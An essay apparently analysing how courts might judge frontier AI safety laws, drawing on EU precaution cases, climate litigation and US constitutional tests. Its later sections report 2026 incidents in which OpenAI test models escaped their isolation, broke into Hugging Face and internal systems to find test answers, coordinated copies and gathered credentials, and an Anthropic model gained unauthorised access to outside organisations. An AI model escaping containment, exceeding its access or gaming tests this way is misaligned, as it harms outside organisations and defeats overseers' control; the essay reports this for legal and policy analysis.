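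Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and secure the models against theft and tampering. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control as one of these risks, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Unlike SB 53, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

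These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. None of the three American state laws allows a dangerous model to be taken off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

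The first investigations concern loss of control. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) describes two incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

If the AI Office ordered a recall after such an incident, the developer could no longer call loss of control purely hypothetical under *Pfizer*, because models have escaped their test environments. It could still argue that a mass-casualty escape is conjecture. The Commission would have to explain the steps from a test escape to mass casualties, as it did for spray and soil, and support them with evidence.

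The second step would favour the Commission if it had taken expert advice. The Commission can test the model itself and consult a panel of 60 independent scientists. According to the Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel*, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October 2026. The Commission could then choose a low tolerance for risk, but it could not require a guarantee that the model will never escape.

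Proportionality would probably be the hardest step. A developer could argue that stricter isolation or closer monitoring would work as well as a recall, and the Commission would have to show why not. An order to hand over test results would be much easier to defend. The developer might not bear the burden of proof that Bayer did, since the AI Act does not require approval before a model goes on sale. But the developer must assess systemic risks, and a poor assessment would count against it.

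The present investigations may depend instead on whether the Act applies to the labs' testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers what the labs did in testing. The precautionary principle can justify strong measures within the Commission's powers, but it does not create a power that the legislature withheld.

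### Who can challenge the Commission

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine or recall under these powers, and no court challenge to their use was publicly known.

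A developer can ask the General Court to annul a binding decision addressed to it, normally within two months, and can appeal to the European Court of Justice on points of law. If the Commission imposes a fine, the judges can cancel, reduce or increase it. The deadline for challenging the Act directly has passed, but a developer can still argue that a provision is invalid when it challenges a decision based on that provision. Apple used the same kind of action against a decision under the EU's digital competition rules and lost in July 2026 (Digital Journal, *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules*, 2026).

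Other people find it much harder to bring a case. A competitor or advocacy group usually has to show that a decision concerns it directly and individually, which people who fear a general catastrophe can rarely do. They may be able to join someone else's case, as beekeepers and Greenpeace did on the Commission's side in *Bayer*.

Member states can sue the Commission for being too lenient, and they need not show any special interest. Sweden did so over the weedkiller paraquat, and in 2007 the General Court annulled the Commission's approval of it. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* describes the precautionary principle as an inner limit on the EU institutions' broad discretion. A government that thought the AI Office was ignoring the risk of losing control of AI could make a similar argument, although the AI Act's criteria are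 less specific than those for pesticides.

### Sunstein's objection and the replies

Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option. It requires us to avoid anything that might cause serious harm, and both allowing a risky technology and banning it might do so. Farmers who lose one antibiotic might have more sick animals and treat them with other antibiotics. A rule that delays an AI model able to find software flaws might also delay the people who want to fix those flaws.

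Sunstein thought the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, and they mind losing what they have more than missing a future benefit. They also tend to ignore probability when an outcome frightens them.

He proposed a narrower rule for catastrophes. When nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes and some of them are catastrophic, a government may choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a method called maximin. He added that the government must consider what the precaution costs and whether it could itself lead to catastrophe.

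Maximin is a poor test for some AI policies. SB 53 might make a catastrophe less likely, but the worst outcome is as bad with the law as without it. Strict maximin therefore gives no reason to adopt SB 53, and would favour only a measure that ruled the catastrophe out, such as a ban. To defend a law that only reduces the danger, a state has to make some claim about probability, even if it can't give a number.

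Noah Sachs, one of the defenders of precaution who answered Sunstein, argued in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011) that the strong form is only a starting presumption against an activity. The regulator can approve the activity once its sponsor has produced good enough evidence of safety, as happens every year with new drugs. This answers Sunstein's charge that the principle leads to paralysis, but it works less well when nobody knows what evidence of safety would look like.

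The philosopher Daniel Steel gave a stronger reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argued that we should apply the same standard of evidence to a danger and to the side effects of preventing it. If only the danger meets the standard, the principle recommends the precaution and there is no deadlock. Stephen Gardiner (2006) defended maximin on the condition that decision-makers consider only realistic outcomes, which is close to the first step of *Pfizer*.

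Other defenders rely on history. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* recounts that in early 1988 a senior British official told colleagues there was no evidence BSE could infect people, but that they could not say there was no risk. Eight years later, the government announced a probable link between BSE and human disease. Such cases show that delay can be deadly, but not how often early warnings are false, because the collection concentrates on warnings that proved justified.

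The test that European courts use survives Sunstein's objection, because proportionality requires them to consider the harm a precaution might do, but the objection does expose a weakness in how they apply the test. In *Bayer*, the Commission admitted that it lacked a complete overview of the pesticides farmers could use instead, and the judges accepted this. If the substitutes had been worse for bees, the ban could have harmed the insects it was meant to protect.

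### What an American court could borrow

American judges already use parts of the European test. Wright's limit on guesswork in *Ethyl* has much the same effect as the European rule against purely hypothetical risks. A court reviewing a New York regulation on frontier models could also borrow the European distinction between the scientific question, which requires evidence, and the question of how much risk to accept, which is for elected officials and those they authorize to decide.

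American judges can't use the precautionary principle to enlarge an agency's powers. The statute determines how much proof the agency needs, as with the significant-risk threshold in the benzene case. They also can't make a developer prove its model safe just because the danger is uncertain. A legislature can require that proof, as Congress did for new drugs in 1938.

For statutes, the European test can be stricter than American law. In *Afton Chemical* (2010), a sister company of Ethyl challenged the EU legislature's limits on a manganese fuel additive. The European Court of Justice upheld the limits, but it required the legislature to show that it had considered the relevant facts. California would not have to show this on rational basis review, so a developer in such a case would be better off under *Pfizer*, which at least requires a scientific assessment. Under heightened scrutiny, the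 developer would be better off under American law, because a reasonable doubt about safety would probably not be enough to justify the statute.

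## Climate cases: harms that cross state borders

The EU's pesticide ban protected bees in the same countries whose farmers had to stop using the chemicals. But if a state frontier safety law such as California's SB 53 prevented a pandemic, most of the people it saved would live outside the state, and a model trained elsewhere could still cause another. American judges have faced both difficulties in climate cases, because carbon dioxide from every country mixes into one atmosphere and no single government can stop the warming.

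### A small reduction in a shared harm

The Clean Air Act's endangerment test, which Congress reworded in 1977 after *Ethyl*, also applies to pollutants from new cars. If the EPA judges that a pollutant meets the test, it must set standards. In 2003 the agency refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Twelve states sued, along with cities and environmental groups, and won 5–4 at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007).

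Much of the argument was about standing, the requirement that a plaintiff has suffered or faces an injury the court can remedy. The EPA argued that the harm from greenhouse gases was too widespread to support standing. Justice Stevens, who had also written the main benzene opinion, replied that a harm can be widely shared and still be concrete. According to uncontested evidence, the sea had risen 10 to 20 centimetres over the twentieth century, and Massachusetts, which owns much of its coastline, was losing land.

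The EPA also argued that new American cars contributed too little for a rule to make any difference, particularly with emissions growing in China and India. Stevens thought that, by this reasoning, nobody could challenge a small step in court. Most suits against regulators would then fail, because governments usually deal with large problems a step at a time. He also noted that American transport emitted more than 1.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1999, over 6% of the world total. Cutting that would slow the growth of global emissions whatever other countries did.

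Stevens concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real", and that regulation would reduce it to some extent. In a footnote he quoted a lower court's view that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in probability a plaintiff must show. Wright had made the same trade-off between probability and severity in *Ethyl*. The footnote is the most useful passage in the opinion for people who fear an AI disaster, but they could not rely on it alone, because Massachusetts had already lost land and Stevens gave it "special solicitude" as a sovereign state with a statutory right to challenge the EPA.

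In dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that global warming might be a crisis, but he thought the plaintiffs had to trace one injury, the loss of coastal land, through every step of their argument. All American cars produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gases, and the rule would cover only new ones. About 80% of global emissions came from other countries. He saw no evidence that cutting a fraction of 4% would save any land in Massachusetts. He also distrusted the forecast of land loss. One expert predicted that the sea would rise by 20 to 70 centimetres by 2100, but the computer model that mapped the land at risk had an average error of about 30 centimetres and a maximum error of 70.

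The mapping error is a weak objection, because a higher sea floods more land even if the error leaves doubt about which plots. Roberts had a stronger objection about the remedy. Stevens never estimated how much land the rule would save, and it was presumably very little. The majority's reasoning still works for climate change because warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions, so a small cut brings a small benefit.

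The Court then held that the EPA could not refuse to act merely because some uncertainty remained. If the uncertainty was so profound that the agency could not form a judgment, it had to say so. Justice Antonin Scalia replied in a second dissent that the EPA had said almost that when it quoted a National Research Council report, which found that the causal link could not be "unequivocally established". A federal agency with a similar duty over AI would have to explain why disagreement among experts prevented it from forming a judgment, not just cite the disagreement as a reason to wait.

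### The EPA reverses itself

The EPA formally found in 2009 that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger the public, and it withdrew that finding on 12 February 2026. Massachusetts, California and other states challenged the withdrawal in March, and their case was still pending on 19 November (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). Environmental and public health groups have also challenged the procedure the agency followed (Chemnick 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*).

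When it proposed the withdrawal in 2025, the EPA argued that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. On that reading, the statute does not cover global harms, however serious. The agency also called regulation of vehicle emissions "futile". *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), an article hostile to the challengers, quotes their complaint that the EPA replaced its futility analysis between the proposal and the final rule.

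The dispute about small steps has therefore returned, now over whether an agency may decline to act because its action would contribute little. None of the five justices in the 2007 majority still sits on the Court. If judges accept the futility argument, a federal agency might use it to reject AI rules, reasoning that foreign developers would continue regardless. The argument would be weaker against a state law on rational basis review. Stevens drew his point about small steps partly from *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), a rational basis case in which the Court let a legislature address a problem one part at a time.

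### Protecting people in other states

Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a state law's benefits to people outside the state may not count at all. An Illinois statute allowed a state official to block takeover bids for companies with certain ties to Illinois. MITE, a company based in Connecticut, ignored the statute and offered $28 a share for Chicago Rivet & Machine. Chicago Rivet's shareholders lived all over the country, with 27% of them in Illinois.

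The U.S. Supreme Court struck the statute down in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982). It held that Illinois could protect its own investors but had "no legitimate interest in protecting nonresident shareholders", so there was "nothing to be weighed in the balance" in the law's favour where it burdened sales outside Illinois. The Court also thought the benefits to residents were mostly speculative, because federal law already gave shareholders much the same protection. A developer could cite this decision against SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk does not require any of the harm to occur in California.

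Later decisions limit the reach of *MITE*. In *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp.* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Indiana takeover law that applied only to companies incorporated in Indiana. The state could regulate its own corporations even though some of the shareholders who benefited lived elsewhere. In *Diamond Multimedia v. Superior Court* (1999), as quoted by the legal site Alexi, the California Supreme Court accepted that a state may not count the protection of non-resident shareholders, but held that California has its own interest in preventing fraud. On this reasoning, a state can stop people inside its borders from harming outsiders.

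### California's fuel standard

California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard, by contrast, concerns emissions in other places that harm Californians. From 2011 it required fuel suppliers to keep the average carbon intensity of their fuel below a limit that fell each year. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emissions a fuel causes over its life cycle per unit of energy. Midwestern ethanol could have a higher carbon intensity than chemically identical ethanol from California, partly because of the electricity its makers used. Farm and fuel groups sued, arguing that California was discriminating against other states and regulating their farms and factories.

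In the Ninth Circuit's *Rocky Mountain Farmers Union v. Corey* (2013), Judge Ronald Gould rejected most of the challengers' claims. California's legislature had found that warming threatened the state's coast, farms and water supply, and Gould cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* to support treating these as local threats. Greenhouse gases from an ethanol plant in Iowa contribute to those threats as much as gases from a plant in Fresno. California could therefore reward cleaner production of the fuel it bought, even if it hoped to change how producers elsewhere made their fuel, but it could not control sales wholly outside the state.

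Gould also held that a state may demand reports from out-of-state producers before they sell there, which helps a disclosure law like SB 53. In 2023 the Supreme Court confirmed, in a case about pork, that a state law is not invalid merely because it affects conduct in other states.

*Massachusetts* supports Gould's argument only in part. That decision established that rising seas hurt a state enough for it to sue, but it did not consider how much good the state's own law would do. Gould left the trial court to weigh burdens against benefits if it found no discrimination. But California replaced the early versions of the standard, and the Ninth Circuit later dismissed the challenges to them as moot, according to Justia's *Rocky Mountain Farmers Union v. Corey* (2019).

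The opposing judges made their best case in *Rocky Mountain Farmers Union, et al v. James Goldstene, et al* (2014), when the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the dispute. Judge Milan Smith, writing for six judges, argued that states have wide discretion over local problems but may not solve them at other states' expense. Nine states that grow corn or make ethanol had complained that California interfered with their right to regulate their own farms. Smith also stressed that California had admitted its standard would do little by itself to prevent an environmental catastrophe, although the size of its market gave it power over producers everywhere.

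A rough calculation supports him on the size of the effect. California produces about 1% of the world's greenhouse gases, transport accounted for about 40% of that, and the standard aimed at a 10% cut, which works out to about 0.04% of world emissions.

Gould replied by citing the passage in *Massachusetts* on small steps, and said other states might copy a successful experiment. Oregon and Washington did adopt similar fuel standards. The same argument can be made for frontier safety laws, since New York and Illinois followed California within ten months. But imitation increases the benefit only if the law works.

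Smith's strongest complaint was about fairness between states, since voters in Iowa cannot remove California's legislators. Gould did not fully answer it. His best evidence of fairness was that the rules on crude oil also burdened major Californian producers, who could lobby against them at home.

### Suits that ask a court to order climate action

When plaintiffs have sued to make a government do more about climate change, the outcome has depended heavily on what the court would have had to order.

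In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), 21 young people asked the courts to order a federal plan to phase out fossil fuels. The Ninth Circuit accepted that some had concrete injuries, such as repeated flooding at home. It also thought they had enough evidence of causation for a trial, since the United States had produced over a quarter of the world's emissions since 1850. The court nevertheless dismissed the case by two votes to one, because the majority thought that the plan alone would not stop the warming and that judges would have to supervise national energy policy for many years. Judge Josephine Staton dissented, arguing that slowing climate change perceptibly would be a sufficient remedy.

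The young plaintiffs in *Held v. Montana* asked for a much simpler remedy, one that did not require a judge to design an energy policy. They challenged a Montana statute that barred state agencies from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews, relying on the state constitution's guarantee of "a clean and healthful environment". Montana argued that its emissions were too small to affect the global climate. In December 2024, the state's supreme court struck down the statute by six votes to one, holding that Montana still owed its residents that right.

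In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Netherlands produced only about half a percent of world emissions, but the court held that every country must do its share. The 25% target came from the bottom of a range for developed countries that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, had published in 2007. Nobody has an equivalent figure for how much a country should reduce the risk from AI.

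In *KlimaSeniors v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women said that heatwaves endangered their health. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated their right to respect for private and family life, partly because it had never set a carbon budget. It was enough that reasonable measures might have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, so the association did not have to prove that Swiss policy had caused any particular heatwave. But the court rejected the claims of four individual women because they had not shown that they were affected severely enough. It also let Switzerland choose its own measures.

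On the same day, the court refused to hear a complaint by six young people from Portugal against 32 other countries. It held that people do not come under a country's jurisdiction just because its emissions affect them. So under European human rights law, a government owes protection against a global harm mainly to people on its own territory.

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice found in a unanimous, non-binding advisory opinion that countries must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A country can be responsible even when many others contributed to the harm, but to obtain compensation, an injured country must still show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link. The duty to prevent serious harm across borders is older than climate law and might extend to AI, but the care it requires depends on how well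 governments understand the danger.

Some American local governments have asked for money instead. The city and county of Boulder are suing Exxon Mobil and Suncor under Colorado law for climate damage, and the companies argue that federal law bars the claim. The Supreme Court heard the case on 5 October 2026. Its ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026). *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (Thakore and Kim, 2026) reports that the Trump administration urged the justices to end the suit.

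If the companies win on the ground that only federal law can govern harms that cross borders, AI developers will have a new argument against state safety laws. A ruling based on the Clean Air Act would help them much less, because Congress had passed no comparable statute on AI by mid-2026.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Climate plaintiffs can rely on thermometers, tide gauges and attribution science. To find out how far emissions are to blame for a type of heatwave, researchers estimate its yearly probability in today's climate (P₁) and in a climate without human emissions (P₀). The share of the present risk that comes from emissions is

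1 − P₀ / P₁

If emissions have raised the chance of an event from 1% to 4%, they account for three quarters of the risk. Nobody can do this calculation for an AI catastrophe, because there is no record from which to estimate either probability. Courts have also relied on the IPCC's reports, whose summaries governments approve line by line. The nearest equivalent for AI, the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, found that experts disagreed widely about loss of control. A judge could accept everything in *Massachusetts* and still find that a state had not shown a comparable trend for AI.

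Harm from an AI disaster might be easier to trace to its source than harm from climate change. Carbon from one refinery mixes with carbon from all the others, while a developer's logs might show which model helped an attacker. That evidence would help victims who sue for damages, but it would come too late for a state defending a preventive law.

The small-step argument also applies to AI if several developers each add to the danger. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 4.9%. A state law that halves the risk at three of them lowers the total to about 3.5%. Most of the danger remains, but if a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the reduction is worth far more than $50 million a year.

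This assumes that the other two developers do not become more dangerous in response. California's fuel regulators worried about a similar problem they called fuel shuffling. A supplier could send its cleanest fuel to California and the rest elsewhere without changing total emissions. AI developers might likewise move their riskiest work beyond the law's reach, or lose ground to a careless competitor abroad. A challenger with evidence of either would have a better argument than one who merely pointed out that the law covers only part of the problem.

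California has an advantage it lacked in the fuel case, because it is mostly regulating companies within its borders. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google in Mountain View. *CTS* and *Diamond Multimedia* support the state's claim to an interest in what those companies do to people outside the state. Because the law burdens local firms, it is also hard to accuse California of protecting them from competition. New York and Illinois have fewer frontier developers and would have to rely more on the danger to their own residents. California's claim is also weaker when SB 53 applies to a company that develops and tests its models in another state.

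The developer's location could matter a great deal if a court counted only local benefits. If the court counted the whole loss, the hypothetical $50 million law would break even by cutting the probability of a $100 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points. If the damage would spread evenly across the United States and the court counted only the 12% that fell on Californians, the law would need to cut the probability by about 0.4 points. If the damage would spread evenly across the world, Californians' share would be about 0.5% and the required cut would be 10 points, far more than a reporting law could plausibly achieve.

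Cutting the yearly chance of human extinction by one in 8 million would justify SB 53's cost, even if a court counted only the deaths of 39 million Californians. A strict rule that courts count only in-state harms therefore matters most for disasters that are large but survivable. For those, California would do better to defend SB 53 as a law about the conduct of Californian companies.

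## Whether alignment risk is a legitimate state interest

California can defend SB 53 as a law about the conduct of Californian companies, but it must still name a purpose that the Constitution allows it to pursue, which lawyers call a legitimate interest. Under most constitutional tests, a state without one loses before the court weighs the law's benefits against its burdens. No American court is known to have ruled on whether keeping AI systems under human control qualifies.

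### How low the bar usually is

Whether an interest is legitimate depends on the kind of purpose a law has, not the size of the problem. Public health, public safety and the prevention of fraud all qualify, and courts have rejected few purposes. In *Department of Agriculture v. Moreno* (1973), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that denied food stamps to households of unrelated people, because Congress wanted to exclude hippies. In 2013 the Fifth Circuit ruled for Louisiana monks who made wooden coffins. State law allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell coffins, and the judges concluded that it did nothing except protect those directors from competition.

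Public safety has been an accepted purpose for much longer. During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered its residents to get vaccinated. A pastor named Henning Jacobson refused and was fined $5. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld the order 7–2 without hearing the evidence he had offered that vaccination was useless and dangerous. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a legislature may choose between rival medical theories, and that a court should step in only if a health law has no "real or substantial relation" to health or plainly invades fundamental rights. But smallpox was already killing people, so Jacobson disputed only the remedy. A state that regulates AI to prevent loss of control can't point to a harm already under way, so a challenger could also dispute the danger.

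Modern rational basis review is even more lenient. A federal statute required cable television systems to get a local franchise, but exempted those that served only commonly owned buildings and used no public streets. Operators who had linked separately owned buildings sued. The appeals court could not think of a reason for the distinction and asked the Federal Communications Commission for one. The agency knew of none beyond what one judge had already suggested. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the distinction anyway in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993). Justice Clarence Thomas supplied possible reasons, such as that a single landlord could bargain with the cable operator for all the tenants. Congress did not need to have had this reason in mind, and the reason only had to be arguable, not correct. Thomas added that lawmakers may rely on "rational speculation" without any evidence.

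Under this test, a developer gains little by calling alignment risk speculative. Justice Stevens agreed with the result in *Beach* but objected that a test satisfied by any conceivable facts is "tantamount to no review at all". He was right that the test screens out few laws. A court applying it would uphold a useless AI law almost as readily as a good one, so a state's victory would not show that the danger is real.

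Challengers occasionally win by showing that the facts have changed. In 1938, the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on filled milk, skimmed milk with added vegetable fat. A federal court in Illinois struck down the same ban in 1972 because the market had changed so much that the original reasons no longer made sense. If researchers found a reliable way to keep AI systems under control, developers might make a similar argument.

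### Laws passed while scientists disagree

Scientific disagreement usually gives a legislature more freedom. The best-known authority for this is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), which upheld a federal ban on one method of second-trimester abortion by five votes to four. Doctors disagreed about whether that method was ever the safest one for some women, and Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that legislatures have wide discretion where there is "medical and scientific uncertainty". But he also held that judges must review Congress's factual findings themselves when constitutional rights are at stake, and he did not accept its false finding that no medical school taught the method.

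The uncertainty in *Carhart* was about the harm the ban might do, whereas the main uncertainty with a frontier safety law is about the harm it might prevent. *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025) is closer in this respect. The Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold Tennessee's ban on puberty blockers and hormones as treatments for gender dysphoria in minors. It applied rational basis review, and it quoted Kennedy's words because doctors disagreed about the treatments' risks as well as their benefits. California could cite *Skrmetti* to argue that lawmakers may act on one side of an unresolved scientific dispute, though by the same reasoning their freedom to do so should shrink as the science becomes settled.

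### Maine's ban on imported baitfish

None of these cases shows what happens when a state has to prove its interest with evidence, as Maine had to in a case about minnows.

Robert Taylor, who ran a bait business in Maine, arranged for a delivery of 158,000 golden shiners from another state despite a 1959 Maine statute that banned the import of live baitfish. Federal prosecutors charged him under a law against moving wildlife across state lines in violation of state law, and Taylor replied that Maine's ban violated the dormant Commerce Clause. Because the ban openly discriminated against fish from other states, Maine had to prove that it served a legitimate local purpose and that no available nondiscriminatory measure could serve that purpose as well.

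Three scientists testified for the prosecution that imported baitfish threatened Maine's wild fish in two ways. The baitfish often carried three types of parasite that were uncommon in Maine. Shipments could also contain other species, which might eat native fish or compete with them to an extent that nobody could predict. An expert who examined Taylor's shipment found two of the parasites and some tadpoles and crayfish. Inspection was not a practical alternative to the ban, because testing a fish for parasites killed it. Biologists had worked out how to test a sample of a salmon or trout shipment, but not of a baitfish shipment. Taylor's expert answered that the parasites posed no significant threat in the wild, and that nobody had developed a test for baitfish because it wasn't needed.

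The trial judge believed the prosecution's scientists, partly because Taylor's expert had testified mostly about commercial hatcheries and did not know the region's fisheries. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed. It noted that Maine was apparently the only state with a complete ban and that fish could swim in from New Hampshire.

The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Maine by 8–1 in *Maine v. Taylor* (1986). Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the state could guard against "imperfectly understood environmental risks", even if these might "ultimately prove to be negligible". Maine did not have to wait until the damage was irreversible or scientists agreed, nor did it have to develop an inspection method at unknown cost. Taylor and other dealers were free to develop one, and if they succeeded, Maine might no longer be able to justify its ban.

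Stevens dissented alone. He accepted that Maine had an interest in protecting its lakes, but thought that a state which openly discriminates should lose when the evidence about the danger is ambiguous.

*Taylor* is probably the best precedent for a state defending a law on alignment risk. Maine won under a much stricter test than SB 53 is likely to face, since SB 53 treats developers from every state alike. It won even though the experts disagreed and nobody had estimated the probability of serious damage. No accepted test can certify that an AI model will stay under control, but under Blackmun's reasoning about inspection, a state need not wait for one before it regulates.

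Maine v. Taylor has limits as a precedent. The justices asked only whether the trial judge had clearly made a mistake, so the result might have been the opposite if the judge had believed Taylor's expert. Maine's parasites were also known organisms, and the expert had found two of them in the shipment. The scientists disagreed about how much damage the parasites would do, whereas experts on AI dispute the mechanism by which people would lose control of it.

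### Misuse and loss of control

California may never have to answer that harder question, because SB 53 also covers misuse. States have long regulated explosives, poisons and dangerous germs, and nobody doubts that they may try to stop people from killing with them. A challenger could dispute only how much an AI model adds to the danger, and developers' own statements support the states on that point. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in early 2026 of "a serious risk of a major attack" that might kill millions, according to the news site SOFX.

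Because a developer writes a single framework covering every kind of catastrophe, the state could defend most of SB 53 under rational basis review by citing the risk of misuse alone. A cautious judge would probably prefer to decide the case on that ground.

The duty to assess models used only internally is harder to justify without alignment risk, because outsiders can misuse those models only by stealing them or getting in. A future law might also deal with loss of control alone, for instance by requiring a way to shut a model down, as SB 1047 would have done. In a challenge to such a law, the state would need to show that alignment risk is itself a legitimate concern. The argument has four premises:

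1. Protecting people from mass death and destruction is a proper purpose of state law.
2. An AI system that escapes human control could cause harm on that scale.
3. Credible evidence makes this more than conjecture.
4. The statute could plausibly reduce the danger.

Unless Congress has taken over a subject, a state may protect its residents from a danger that also threatens everyone else, as Massachusetts did with smallpox. A challenger could accept that public safety is a proper purpose and still argue that AI catastrophes are a federal matter, as reactor accidents are. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that states may not regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants. It allowed California to suspend approvals of new plants only because the state's reasons were economic. But the bar on state safety regulation in that case came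 from an act of Congress.

### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Informed sceptics dispute the second premise most. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case against it. They distinguish a model's abilities in a laboratory from the power that people give it in the world. They argue that organizations adopt a new technology over decades and limit what it may do while they learn to trust it. On this view, people can then control very capable systems with familiar methods, such as restricted permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and safety does not depend on giving a machine the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero.

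Other sceptics doubt that a machine would ever try to escape. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, has argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that people and animals have that desire because they evolved it.

Neither argument rules out the second premise. An AI system could do serious damage without seeking power if it needed access to other computers to finish a task. Familiar controls work only if developers apply them, and a company in a hurry may not. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that a catastrophe from loss of control is far from inevitable, and they may well be right that it is unlikely. But Maine only had to show that the risk of parasites destroying a fishery was real enough to guard against while scientists studied it, not that this outcome was likely.

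Their policy advice also helps the states' case. They oppose attempts to restrict who may have powerful AI, but they support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, partly because these would reduce the uncertainty. SB 53 contains versions of all three, so a legislator who agreed with their whole essay could still have voted for it.

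### What the 2026 incidents prove

A state in late 2026 has much better evidence for the third premise than California had when it passed SB 53. Under a stricter test than rational basis review, witnesses would have to present some of this evidence, and federal rules would limit their testimony. A judge may admit an expert's opinion only if it is more likely than not that the opinion rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received massive doses. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could exclude their testimony because there was "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

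An AI expert who reasons from a laboratory incident to a mass-casualty disaster should expect the same objection. The expert could reliably testify that a model defeated certain controls on a certain day, but the dispute would be about the later steps in the reasoning.

The most serious incident is the intrusion into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking skills in July 2026 when the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's, mainly to find answers to test problems they could not solve. No human had told any of them to attack another company. An unreleased research model did most of this. Many copies of it, running as separate agents, found a way to exchange messages and divide the work. Some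 agents refused to take part after recognizing that the activity was wrong.

The incident shows that current models can defeat real containment measures and attack outsiders without being instructed to. Both are close to behaviours in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The incident also weakens LeCun's argument, because OpenAI found that some agents began to collect credentials and access that might be useful later, which required no wish to dominate. But nobody died, and the state would have to infer that a similar intrusion could reach a hospital or a power grid and do damage on the scale the statute requires.

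OpenAI's account could also help a challenger. The models ran without many of the safeguards that protect the company's customers. In later tests, adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A monitoring system the company already had would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that ordinary controls would have worked. A state could reply that OpenAI had those controls but did not apply them to these tests, which is the kind of gap that a law on internal safety practices might close.

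How far the incident should change anyone's mind depends on a ratio:

new odds of catastrophe = old odds × (chance of such an incident if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if the danger is not)

Suppose one legislator puts the chance that loss of control will ever cause a mass-casualty disaster at 1 in 1,000, and another puts it at 1 in a million. If both consider the July intrusion ten times as likely in a world where the danger is real as in one where it is not, their estimates rise to about 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, which still differ a thousandfold. A sceptic who expects such intrusions from any powerful, badly supervised software would put that ratio near one and barely change their estimate. This view has some support, because OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score in a way its designers did not intend. Researchers had observed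 reward hacking in simple game-playing programs a decade earlier. No expert can calculate the ratio from data, so a court would hear arguments for a high or low figure rather than a measurement.

If OpenAI sued, the state could use the company's report as evidence, because the rules allow a party's own statements to be used against it. If another developer sued, the report would ordinarily be hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. So would a news story such as *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). The state would then do better to call an investigator, such as one from METR or Redwood Research, two research organizations that studied the models' behaviour independently and published their own report.

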